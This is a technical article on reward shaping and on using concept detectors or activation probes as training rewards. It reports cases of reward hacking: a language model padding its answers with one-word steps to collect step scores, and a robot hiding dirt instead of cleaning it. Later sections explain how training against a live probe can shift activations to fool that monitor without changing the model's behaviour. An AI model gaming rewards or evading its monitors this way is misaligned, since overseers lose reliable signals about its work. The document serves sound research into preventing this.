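Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state leaves the optimal policies and the ranking of those states unchanged. But Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this constant can determine whether an agent learns the task in the time available.

Their explanation starts from the first update. Before an agent has learned anything, all its Q-values equal some starting value Q₀. Trying an action raises its estimate only if

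shaped reward + γ × Q₀ > Q₀,

that is, if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) × Q₀. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.05. A good move that raises the potential from 0.50 to 0.55 pays 0.95 × 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.0225, which is too little. The estimate falls, and the agent turns to other actions even though it has just made progress. If the designer subtracts 1 from every non-terminal potential, the same move pays 0.0725 and its estimate rises. A move back from 0.55 to 0.50 pays −0.025, so its estimate still falls. By Wiewiora's equivalence, subtracting 1 from the potentials simply cancels the starting value of 1.

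Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one and earned reward only at the goal. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so it gave perfect guidance. They tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, each with several shifts of the potential. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps. Even with the optimal values as potentials on a 25-by-25 grid, agents with starting values of −1 or 1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps, while a starting value of 0.01 worked well.

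The potential of the final states must stay at zero, so it cannot shift with the others. In a version of the grid where every step gives a reward of -1, the shift that matches a starting value of 0 lowers the other potentials by 20. Ending an episode then initially looks like a gain of about 20, even if the episode ends only because time has run out. Some runs learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to a spot where an earlier episode had timed out. With unlimited training, the guarantee would eventually outweigh this effect, but these agents had a fixed number of steps.

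The effect also appeared when a neural network replaced the table of Q-values. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents with a zero or negative shift in their rewards learned faster than agents without shaping, and every positive shift left performance near zero. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably. A designer who uses a detector as a potential should therefore try several shifts before concluding that the detector's score doesn't help.

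### Detectors that change during training

So far Φ has been fixed, but designers often refit a detector as training goes on. A detector that reads the agent's own activations can change even if nobody refits it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if each state's potential is taken at the time the agent visited it:

F = γ × Φ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

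where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. The payments then cancel as before, since the amount the agent repays on leaving a state is the amount it received on arrival.

The pairing is easy to get wrong. Suppose an old version of the detector scores K at 0.2 and a new version scores it at 0.4. If the training program uses the new version for arrivals and the old one for departures, each step spent staying at K gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. Staying forever is then worth 1.6, twice as much as exiting to G, so the agent can again collect the bonus repeatedly. A simple safeguard is to store each score when the agent enters a state and subtract that stored score at the next step.

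Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with random potentials. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a cell, the program drew that cell's potential at random from between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials were misleading, tending to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, the shaped agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, but they took longer than agents with no shaping. Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold here, because no set of starting values can account for how the potentials will change.

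Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential, so the potential changes during training. They prove that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ) / (1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper end is only about 0.005. The method sped up training in their tests on 40 Atari games, but the best overall results came with η at about 2, which is outside the proven range for any γ.

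Many modern training programs store past moves and reuse them later, and some rescale rewards as training proceeds. Both practices can also make the amounts stop matching. According to Bahrpeyma, a designer must check for both before relying on the classical guarantees.

### What the guarantee costs a language model

The same cancellation that makes a potential safe also limits what it can do for a language model. Return to the engineer with the Countdown puzzles. In whole-answer training, the prompt is the only state before the answer, and the finished answer ends the episode. With a final potential of zero, the shaping term is

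γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt).

Every answer to the same puzzle gets this same amount, and the training method then subtracts the group's average, so the detector has no effect on training. If the potential of the prompt is 0.4, the four attempts that received 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 from the checker now receive 0.6, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. The leave-one-out method still counts the right answer as +0.93, and the other three count as they did without the detector. Group relative policy optimization also divides by the spread of the rewards, which has not changed either.

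The engineer might instead score the reasoning at many points and reward each change in the score. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel when these changes are summed into a single reward for the answer. If the final potential is set to zero, the total is again −Φ(prompt). If the final potential is left at the detector's score, the total is Φ(answer) − Φ(prompt). Subtracting the group average removes the Φ(prompt) term and leaves the detector's score for the finished answer. This is the additive bonus again, with the same limits on its weight, so rewarding improvement during an answer is no safer here than rewarding a high final score.

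Some methods credit each step of the reasoning only with the rewards that come after it. The potential then does have an effect, though a limited one. From step t onward, the payments add up to −Φ(sₜ), so the return that the method uses for that step becomes

Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

This has the form of a baseline. It depends on the text so far and not on what the model writes next, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. To see why, write π(a) for the probability of a possible next step a, and ∇ for the direction in which the weights must move to raise a quantity. The potential contributes on average

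−Φ(sₜ) × Σ π(a) × ∇ log π(a) = −Φ(sₜ) × ∇ Σ π(a) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1.

A good baseline is still useful. If Φ(sₜ) is close to the reward the model can expect from that point, subtracting it measures how much better or worse than expected the next steps turned out. But a probe like Yeung and Ramaswamy's makes a poor baseline, because it is accurate only at the end of the reasoning, after the model has made most of the decisions a baseline could help judge.

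On a hard puzzle where every answer earns 0.1 from the checker, a potential may make individual updates nonzero, but they still average out to zero, so the detector adds only noise. The engineer wanted the detector for exactly these puzzles. Methods that also train a network to estimate values can gain more, because the potential can give that network a better starting point, much as it does for a table of Q-values.

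Within these limits, the guarantee also holds under a KL penalty, where any added score that varies between answers changes the optimum. A potential-based term with a final potential of zero shifts the penalized objective by the same amount for every policy, so the optimum does not change.

### Models that repeated steps to collect step scores

Language models have reproduced the failure at K almost exactly. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for a correct final answer plus a score added each time the model finished a reasoning step. The step scores came from a process reward model, a network trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct, and so in effect a concept detector for "correct step".

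A model with 1.5 billion parameters was less accurate after training with the step scores than with the correctness reward alone. Its answers grew longer and contained many more steps. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It opened with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later wrote "steps" consisting of a single word or an emoji. The total return for this answer was about 146, while a correct final answer is worth 1.

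The detector gave the one-word steps "ready" and "nothing" scores of 0.12 and 0.13, far below those of the opening steps. But each of these steps still added reward, and the model could repeat them indefinitely. At full weight, nine such steps add more reward than a correct answer. Other padding scored higher. When Gao and colleagues repeated an intermediate step in correct solutions, the total reward rose well above that of the originals.

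The two repairs tried were Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so a step that scores below the threshold is penalised and any other step earns nothing. Padding no longer increases the reward, but a model can now avoid penalties by writing fewer steps. Delta replaces each score with the difference between neighbouring steps' scores and drops the score of the last step, where the correctness reward already provides guidance. Most of the scores then cancel in the sum, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes.

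Delta resembles potential-based shaping but does not satisfy the theorem. When the differences cancel, the score of a step that the model wrote remains, so the model can still gain by raising that score, though no longer without limit. Gao and colleagues report that both repairs consistently stabilized training for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. A separate detector that scored only the finished solution did not destabilize training, but it also did not improve on the correctness reward.

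Later work kept the step scores and tried other corrections. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip and Delta alongside two other methods. One corrects bias with local average rewards, and the other trains a separate bias estimator and uses it to penalize length at each step. All four aim to stop a model from earning reward by writing more, and none relies on policy invariance.

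### Flaws in the task reward survive

A potential-based term preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward it is added to. If that reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants, adding the term will not correct it.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides a small example. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering dirt earns as much reward as vacuuming it. Osei added a potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt, or to the bin when the robot was carrying something, because without this guidance the robot rarely found any reward in the time available.

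After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 on the sensor's measure, close to the maximum of 24, but it had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. The shaping had made the task easier to learn, but the robot still received reward for hiding dirt. It delivered dirt only after Osei changed the reward itself to penalize covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning to the training data. The robot then delivered two of the four patches and covered none.

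## Other ways to limit how far a detector can pull the agent

A potential function scores states, but many detectors score something else, such as a robot's choice of grip or the novelty of an agent's whole path so far. With language models, a potential-based term also cancels by the end of the answer, so a correctness detector loses its influence where it is most accurate. Some methods extend the potential-based approach to actions and histories. Others give up exact policy invariance and accept a limited loss to give the detector more influence.

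### Advice about actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping reward becomes

F = γ × Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The payments cancel as before, but the remainder, −Φ(s, a), now differs between actions and can change which one looks best.

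At the junction K, exiting to the goal G is worth 1 and exiting to the decoy D is worth 0.5. Suppose a detector correctly assigns a potential of 0.7 to the exit to G and 0 to the exit to D. Both exits end the episode, so the shaped values are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for G and 0.5 for D. An agent that compares these values chooses D, because subtracting the potential lowers G's value below D's. To avoid this, the agent must add the potentials back whenever it chooses an action, which restores the values of 1 and 0.5. The potentials still help early in training, because adding them back while the learned values are all zero makes the agent try the recommended actions first.

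This repair requires a learner that keeps a value for each action, but a language model trained with policy gradients has only probabilities. If the whole answer is treated as one action, the shaping reward is −Φ(prompt, answer), so using it without the repair would penalize the answers that the detector scores highly.

### Converting an arbitrary reward, and the error in the proof

Most people find it easier to say "reward this action" than to design a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed an automatic conversion. The designer supplies any advice reward A(s, a). While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function Φ from the negative of the advice. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies, on average,

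Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ × Φ(s′, a′).

Rearranging gives γ × Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaped values differ from the task values only by the initial potential. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent would then not need to add anything to the shaped values to recover the task values.

Behboudian and colleagues found that the initial potential is the right correction only for the first move of training. From time t onward, the added rewards sum to −Φₜ, the potential at that time, which is no longer zero. The rearranged equation points to the same problem. Once Φ has settled, the agent receives the task reward plus A on average, and A is the plain bonus that the conversion was supposed to make safe.

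The original experiments used helpful advice, so they did not expose the error. On the 20-by-20 grid described earlier, an agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop, while the converted advice sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues then used a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The converted advice kept the agent from learning the shortest route, even with more exploration.

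Adding back the current potential fixed this, but the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good. When the advice is good, Φ becomes more negative during training. The agent's values reflect rewards based on earlier, less negative potentials, so adding back the latest potential lowers the values of the recommended actions too much.

### Fading the advice to zero

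Behboudian and colleagues replaced the conversion with policy-invariant explicit shaping. The agent learns its values Q from the task reward alone. It learns Φ as before, but uses it only to choose actions, picking the one with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξ × Φ(s, a).

Because Φ adds up negative advice, subtracting it favours recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The agent then learns without advice and finds an optimal policy if it still explores enough. Bahrpeyma classes this as recovery of the optimal solution in the limit, a weaker property than preserving it throughout training.

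The agent reached the optimal policy on the small grid with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an agent without advice on the large grid and in a pole-balancing task. But the best fading time depended on the quality of the advice, which a designer rarely knows in advance. Among the values tried on the small grid, C = 5 worked best with bad advice and C = 50 with good advice.

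Gradually reducing a concept reward's weight to zero during language model training is appealing for a similar reason, but the detector has already changed the model's output probabilities by the time the weight reaches zero. If the model almost never writes the kind of answer that earns a higher task reward, it has few examples to relearn from.

### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Researchers often add a novelty bonus when the task reward is rare. Such bonuses depend on the agent's history and change as it learns, so they don't fit an ordinary potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the bonus normally until the last step of the episode and then charge all of it back. If the episode has N steps and the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the final payment is

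−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻²Fₙ₋₂) / γᴺ⁻¹,

where Fₙ₋₂ stands for the bonus just before the last step. Discounting multiplies this payment by γᴺ⁻¹, so the bonuses add up to exactly zero whatever the agent does. The proof requires episodes that end, and a bonus at each step that does not depend on later actions. A detector that rereads a finished answer and revises the scores of its earlier steps would break that second condition.

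The final charge can be very large. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 stays at K and collects a bonus of 0.2 on each of 99 steps. These bonuses total about 2 when discounted to the start of the episode, but the charge at step 100 is about 68,000. Even in shorter episodes, the agent may learn to avoid states near the end. The normalized version of the method therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected final charge is zero.

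Generalized reward matching lets the designer choose when the agent repays. The program must take back each bonus exactly once, with the right discount, and never before paying it. With a delay of D steps, the payment is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋ᴅ / γᴰ,

and the last step settles whatever remains. With a delay of one step, this amounts to using the bonus for entering a state, divided by γ, as that state's potential. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies can be written as a matching scheme.

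They tested these methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n counts the agent's visits to its current position in that episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step just before reaching the goal lowers the discounted goal reward by 0.005 and adds a bonus of 0.025/(n + 1). Waiting therefore increases the return until the fourth visit, so the plain bonus changes the best policy.

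| Reward | Training steps before the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | not within 10 million | – |
| Plain novelty bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end, normalized | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid at the end, not normalized | not within 10 million | – |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalized | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
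| Repaid after 1 step, normalized | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Subtracting the bonus after 10 steps led the agent to learn quickly and take short routes. The two versions that subtracted it at the end have the same guarantee, but the agent failed to learn the task with one of them.

A second test used a grid with a cliff, where the shortest safe route takes 13 moves and the agent needs no bonus to find it. A plain novelty bonus slowed learning severely and led to longer routes. After 5,000 episodes, only the agents without a bonus and those whose bonus was taken back after one step took the shortest route consistently across ten runs. Some agents with other corrected bonuses still took detours, although their rewards had the same optimal policies as the task.

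### Correcting only the bonuses that change a choice

A method that takes back every bonus also cancels harmless ones. If a detector's score copies the task reward, adding it doubles every reward and leaves the best policy unchanged, but a matching scheme would still remove its effect. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes a bonus only where it would alter the agent's preference.

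Their method keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let V be the value of the current state and Q the task value of the chosen action. The gap between the state's total value and the action's total value is

Ω = (V_task + V_bonus) − (Q_task + F + γ × V_bonus(s′)).

If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, the program adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, the program adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus if necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

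At K, with a detector weight of 1 and the true optimal values, exiting to G is worth 1 and earns no bonus. Exiting to D is worth 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so Ω is −0.5 and the correction cuts D's bonus from 1.0 to just under 0.5. Staying once and then exiting to G is worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the correction cuts that bonus from 0.2 to just under 0.1. The agent still receives a bonus for exiting to D or staying, but exiting to G immediately remains the best option.

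Nobody knows the optimal values before training, so the practical version uses value estimates for the current policy. Its proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training settles only on policies that no small change would clearly improve. But the method works without fixed episodes and allows bonuses that depend on later actions.

Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a novelty bonus to find any. Their bonus rewarded the agent for reaching screens where one network failed to predict the output of a second, fixed network.

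When the bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the final penalty could reach about 10¹⁹. This result comes from a single run of each version. The best delay found for matching was one step, but even then it scored significantly below the plain bonus over ten runs per version.

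Fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training worked well at first, but scores fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. Once the bonus reached zero, the optimal policies were the same as the game's, but the agent still needed the bonus to keep finding points.

Three versions of the action-dependent correction scored higher on average than the plain bonus over 20 runs each, and all three clearly beat fading. Only the best version, which phased in the correction gradually because the value estimates were poor early in training, was significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence of an improvement over the plain bonus, since it comes from several comparisons on one game. The evidence that early, complete repayment fails is much stronger.

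### Multiplying the task score by the detector score

A designer who can accept a limited loss of accuracy has simpler options, such as multiplying the task reward by the detector's score. Suppose the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the detector gives every correct answer a score between m and M, with m above zero. If a policy π gets a share Acc(π) of answers right, its expected reward is Acc(π) times the average score of its correct answers, so it lies between m × Acc(π) and M × Acc(π).

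Let π* be the most accurate policy the model can reach and π′ the one with the highest expected product. Then

m × Acc(π*) ≤ reward of π* ≤ reward of π′ ≤ M × Acc(π′).

Dividing by M gives

Acc(π′) ≥ (m / M) × Acc(π*).

The best policy under the product therefore keeps at least m/M of the best achievable accuracy. The detector's scores for wrong answers have no effect because they are multiplied by zero.

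In the earlier example of a hard puzzle, the usual method is right 30 percent of the time, and the method that always raises the probe score to 0.95 is right 25 percent of the time. Adding the score at a weight of 0.1 favoured the less accurate method. If the probe scores the usual method's right answers at 0.9, multiplying correctness by the score gives the usual method an average reward of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the other method 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375, so the more accurate method earns more.

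The optimum can still move. If the probe scores the usual method's right answers at only 0.7, that method's average reward falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the less accurate method earns a higher average reward. Accuracy then drops from 30 to 25 percent, which is still above the guaranteed minimum of 0.7/0.95 × 30, or about 22 percent. If the model could solve every puzzle, the best policy would remain fully accurate but would write only the highest-scoring right answers.

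The guarantee disappears if m can be zero. In the four-state problem, the detector scores the goal G at 0 and the decoy D at 1.0, so multiplying by the score makes G worth 0 and D worth 0.5. A designer can prevent this by multiplying by 1 − c + c × s instead of the score s. If s lies between 0 and 1, this factor lies between 1 − c and 1. With c = 0.1, the best policy under this reward keeps at least 90 percent of the best accuracy, however badly the detector errs and however the agent manipulates it. A model that can reach 30 percent accuracy would lose at most 3 percentage points, compared with up to 10 if the score were added with a weight of 0.1.

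Rewards for wrong answers weaken the guarantee. The Countdown checker gives a readable but wrong equation 0.1, and the detector might score such an equation at 1. If right answers score between 0.9 and 0.95, then by the same argument the guaranteed accuracy falls from about 28 percent to 20 percent, which is (0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1) / (0.95 − 0.1). The derivation also assumes no KL penalty.

Multiplying doesn't help with the puzzles that led the engineer to use a detector. If wrong answers earn 0 and every attempt is wrong, every product is 0 and the model learns nothing.

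### Selecting which attempts to learn from

A detector can also choose which attempts to use in training and leave their rewards to the checker. Whether this protects the task depends on the details. Suppose the program keeps an attempt y with probability q(y), which the detector determines, and uses a fixed baseline b. The average update is

Σ π(y) × q(y) × (R(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y).

This is the update for a reward of q(y) × (R(y) − b), so selection has changed the training objective. With b = 0, the reward is the task reward multiplied by q(y). If the program skips the checker and makes every kept attempt more likely, the reward is q(y), and the detector has replaced the task reward.

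The program can remove this effect by dividing each kept attempt's contribution by q(y), the probability of keeping it. The average update is then the same as without selection. This requires q(y) to be above zero for every possible answer, so the program must sometimes keep attempts that the detector rejects. The baseline for an attempt also must not depend on that attempt.

Reweighting is useful when checking attempts takes a lot of time or compute. A program might generate 1,000 attempts at a hard puzzle, then keep each one the detector scores highly with 90 percent probability and each of the others with 5 percent probability. If 20 attempts score highly, the program checks about 67, and a good detector makes it likely that any right answer is among them. But a kept attempt with a low score counts 20 times as much as it would without reweighting, so a detector that often misses right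 answers makes the updates noisy.

### Treating the concept as a constraint

Sometimes the concept is a requirement, such as "not toxic". The designer can then maximize the task reward subject to an average detector score of at least c. The usual technique is to train on R + λ × s and adjust the multiplier λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (c − average score)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the score is too low and falls once the score exceeds the threshold. If an optimal policy for the task already meets the requirement, λ can fall to zero and the detector has no influence. Otherwise, the solution is the best policy among those that meet it.

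On the hard puzzle, the usual method averages a probe score of 0.34 over all its answers, so a threshold of 0.3 changes nothing. A threshold of 0.5 requires the model to use the high-scoring method about 26 percent of the time, which lowers accuracy from 30 to 28.7 percent. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the two methods tie at a multiplier of 0.05 / 0.61, or about 0.082. A fixed weight above that would make the high-scoring method best on every attempt, while the constraint requires it only often enough to meet the threshold.

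The limit depends on the threshold. If the model can't reach it, the multiplier λ keeps rising and the detector eventually outweighs the task reward, so the designer should also cap λ. In practice, λ may also oscillate instead of settling. Forbes and colleagues describe a related method by Chen and colleagues that automatically adjusts the weight of a novelty bonus but does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

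A hard limit can give a stronger guarantee if the detector measures exactly what goes wrong. Osei used a fixed multiplier of 2 in the cleaning grid world, with a cost of 1 for covering dirt and 1 for ending an episode with undelivered dirt. In this environment, the sensor's total gain equals the number of deliveries plus the total cost. For example, the penalized robot's final run had a gain of 3, with two deliveries and a cost of 1. So if a program kept the robot's total cost at or below K, deliveries could never fall more than K below the sensor's gain. Osei did not train a robot with such a limit.

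A learned detector would weaken this guarantee by one delivery for every violation it missed. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the robot learned from demonstrations too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the number of deliveries fell towards that of the unpenalized robot.

### What each method preserves and needs

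| Method | What it preserves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on actions | The optimal policies, once the agent adds the advice back | A value estimate for each action |
| Automatic conversion of a reward | Nothing in general as first proposed; the optimal policies after correction | The current potential, added back at every choice; the correction slowed learning in tests |
| Fading advice | The optimal policies once the advice reaches zero | Enough exploration and training afterwards |
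| Repaying the bonus at the end | The optimal policies | Short episodes and bonuses that do not depend on later actions |
| Repaying the bonus after a delay | The optimal policies | Episodes that end, bonuses that do not depend on later actions, and a suitable delay |
| Action-dependent correction | The optimal policies, if training settles on a stable policy | Accurate, separate value estimates for task and bonus |
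| Multiplying by the score | At least m/M of the best achievable accuracy | Zero reward for wrong answers and a positive minimum score for right ones |
| Selecting attempts, with reweighting | The average update, and so the training objective | A known chance above zero of keeping each attempt |
| Selecting attempts, without reweighting | No general guarantee | A separate argument for the chosen selection rule |
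| Constraint with a learned multiplier | The optimal policies that already meet the threshold, if there are any | A reachable threshold and a multiplier that settles |

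## When the detector reads the agent's own activations

The guarantees for added rewards treat a detector's score as a fixed function of something outside the network, such as a state, an action or a finished answer. The engineer's Countdown probe does not meet this condition if it reads the model that is in training, because the score of an answer y then depends on the model's weights, θ, as well as on the answer:

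s(y, θ) = σ(w·h(y, θ) + b).

Training leaves the probe's own weights, w and b, fixed but changes the activations h.

Two networks can give every answer the same probability and still receive different scores. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Suppose someone rotates everything the layers write to this stream and undoes the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. The outputs stay the same, but the probe still reads the old directions. If the stream held only two numbers and right answers produced (3, 0), a quarter turn would change this to (0, 3), and a probe that reads only the first number would get 0 instead of 3.

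The potential-based theorem compares policies under a single reward function. When the probe reads the live network, the reward depends on both the policy and which weights produce it.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y. The expected score is the sum of π(y) × s(y, θ) over all answers. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

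Σ π(y) × s(y, θ) × ∇ log π(y) + Σ π(y) × ∇s(y, θ).

The first term makes high-scoring answers more probable. The second changes the activations behind each answer so that the same text scores higher, without changing which answers the agent chooses. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman et al., 2015) proves a general version of this formula for any mixture of random and differentiable steps. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber et al., 2019) describes the second term as the direct influence of the weights through differentiable paths.

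A policy gradient uses only the first term. The training program runs the probe and treats its score as a constant, an operation called a stop-gradient. Differentiating through the detector also uses the second term. The second term is appealing because it shows how to adjust each weight, while the first relies on trial and error, but *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that the same information is a strong signal for how to break the probe.

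A model with only two weights shows the difference. This example is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. The first weight, a, sets the share of equations that are correct, p = σ(a). The second, c, shifts the probe's input and has no effect on what the model writes. The probe scores correct equations σ(2.2 + c) and wrong ones σ(−1.4 + c). At the start, c is 0 and 30 percent of the model's equations are correct, so the average score is 0.41.

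Raising a increases the average score at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.15. Raising c increases it at a rate of about 0.14. A policy gradient changes only a, because c does not affect the probability of any answer. Differentiating through the probe changes both at similar speeds.

| | Right answers | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
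| After changing only the answers | 90% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| After changing only the activations (c = 4) | 30% | 0.998 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The shift in activations produces the highest average score with no gain in accuracy. It also shrinks the score gap between correct and incorrect equations, from 0.70 at the start to 0.07 with c at 4, so the incentive to write correct equations is about a tenth of what it was. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because it depends only on the output probabilities, which c does not change.

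Real networks have no weight that affects only the probe, but their activations can move in many directions without changing behaviour much. *The future of aligning deep learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) argues that gradient descent will move activations in such a direction, because rotating one representation slightly is much easier than rebuilding the circuits behind a complex behaviour. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained against a frozen probe shifted their activations across its decision boundary while their outputs remained largely harmful.

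Dropping the second term removes the part of the update that optimizes for a higher score on the same text, but the activations still change. Real networks share weights between outputs and activations, so a policy gradient that changes the answers also changes the activations as a side effect.

### When the agent supplies its own potential

Suppose the engineer uses the live probe as a potential function instead of adding its score directly. The potential Φ(s, θ) is the probe's score for the text so far. If the program takes every score from the same version of the network and sets the final potential to zero, the payments over an answer still cancel to

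−Φ(s₀, θ),

where s₀ is the prompt. What this does to training follows from the two-term gradient.

Without differentiation, it does nothing on average, just as with a fixed potential.

With differentiation, the second term becomes −∇Φ(s₀, θ), which trains the network to lower its own score for the prompt. If the opening score is 0.4, shifting the probe's input downward raises the total at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and training keeps pushing the score down until it is close to zero. The network gains little from this, at most 0.4 per puzzle, but it can do so without changing any of the equations it writes. The shift may also lower the probe's scores for other texts, which would spoil it as a monitor. In a real network, the same updates may disturb the answers too.

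If the engineer keeps the probe's score as the final potential, the undiscounted total is Φ(answer, θ) − Φ(prompt, θ). Differentiating this total then trains the network to raise the final score and lower the opening one, which can increase the measured progress without changing the text.

Another problem arises if the program treats the next state's potential as a constant and differentiates only the current state's, as programs that learn values often do with their value estimates. The gradients then no longer cancel between moves. Each reward contributes −∇Φ for the state the agent is leaving, so training lowers the potential throughout the trajectory. The engineer should therefore apply the stop-gradient to both potentials in each reward.

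### Learner-internal potentials and replayed data

Bahrpeyma considers potentials that depend on quantities inside the learner, such as its value estimates, stored experience or current policy. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem allows a potential to change over time, but one that depends on the learner fits the argument only if the "state" includes everything the potential depends on. For an activation probe, that would include the network's weights. Bahrpeyma argues that invariance in this enlarged problem does not imply invariance in the original one, and that a designer should not claim it. A potential that follows a preset schedule is easier to handle, because only time needs to be added to the state.

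Suppose a right equation gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the live probe supplies the potential. One network is right 30 percent of the time, and the probe gives the prompt a score of 0.40 based on that network's activations. Shaping subtracts this score, so the network's average shaped reward is −0.10. A second network is right 25 percent of the time, but its prompt score is only 0.10, so its average is 0.15. The less accurate network gets the higher shaped reward because invariance requires shaping to subtract the same amount from every policy, and here the amount depends on the network.

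A policy gradient never makes this comparison, because it compares answers written by one network. But a designer who saves several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest shaped reward would choose the second network. An evolutionary search, which generates many networks and keeps the best, would do the same. Both methods select networks based on how the score depends on the weights, without computing any derivatives. Choosing between versions by task reward alone avoids the problem.

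Replay, in which a program trains again on stored moves, creates a separate problem because the network that produced the old scores has since changed. Bahrpeyma shows that the two obvious ways to fix mismatched scores also have drawbacks.

One repair is to store both scores when the move happens. The shaping terms then cancel along the original path, but a training batch mixes moves from many paths and many versions of the probe. At the junction K, exiting to the goal G gives a reward of 1 and exiting to the decoy D gives 0.5. Suppose the agent last tried D when the probe scored K at 0.2, and last tried G after the score had risen to 0.8. The stored shaped rewards are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for D and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for G. An agent that learns values from these records will prefer D until it tries D again.

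The other repair is to recompute both scores with the current network each time the program reuses a move. At K this gives −0.3 for D and 0.2 for G, which is the right order. But the potential changes again after the next update, so the agent faces a series of slightly different problems, each safe by itself. The theorem does not address whether a learner can optimize successfully across such a series. Recomputing also requires running the network again on every replayed state.

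Bahrpeyma suggests holding the potential fixed for a block of training, then emptying or reweighting the store before updating the potential, though this discards usable data. If a language model program scores each answer with the version of the model that wrote it, and discards the answer after training on it, there are no old scores to mix with new ones, but the reward still changes from one batch to the next.

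### What a frozen copy fixes

Running the probe on a frozen copy removes the dependence on θ, because the score is then s(y), a fixed function of the prompt and the answer. The second term of the gradient is zero, so training can raise the score only by changing what the agent writes. Rotating the agent's residual stream as described above would not change the score.

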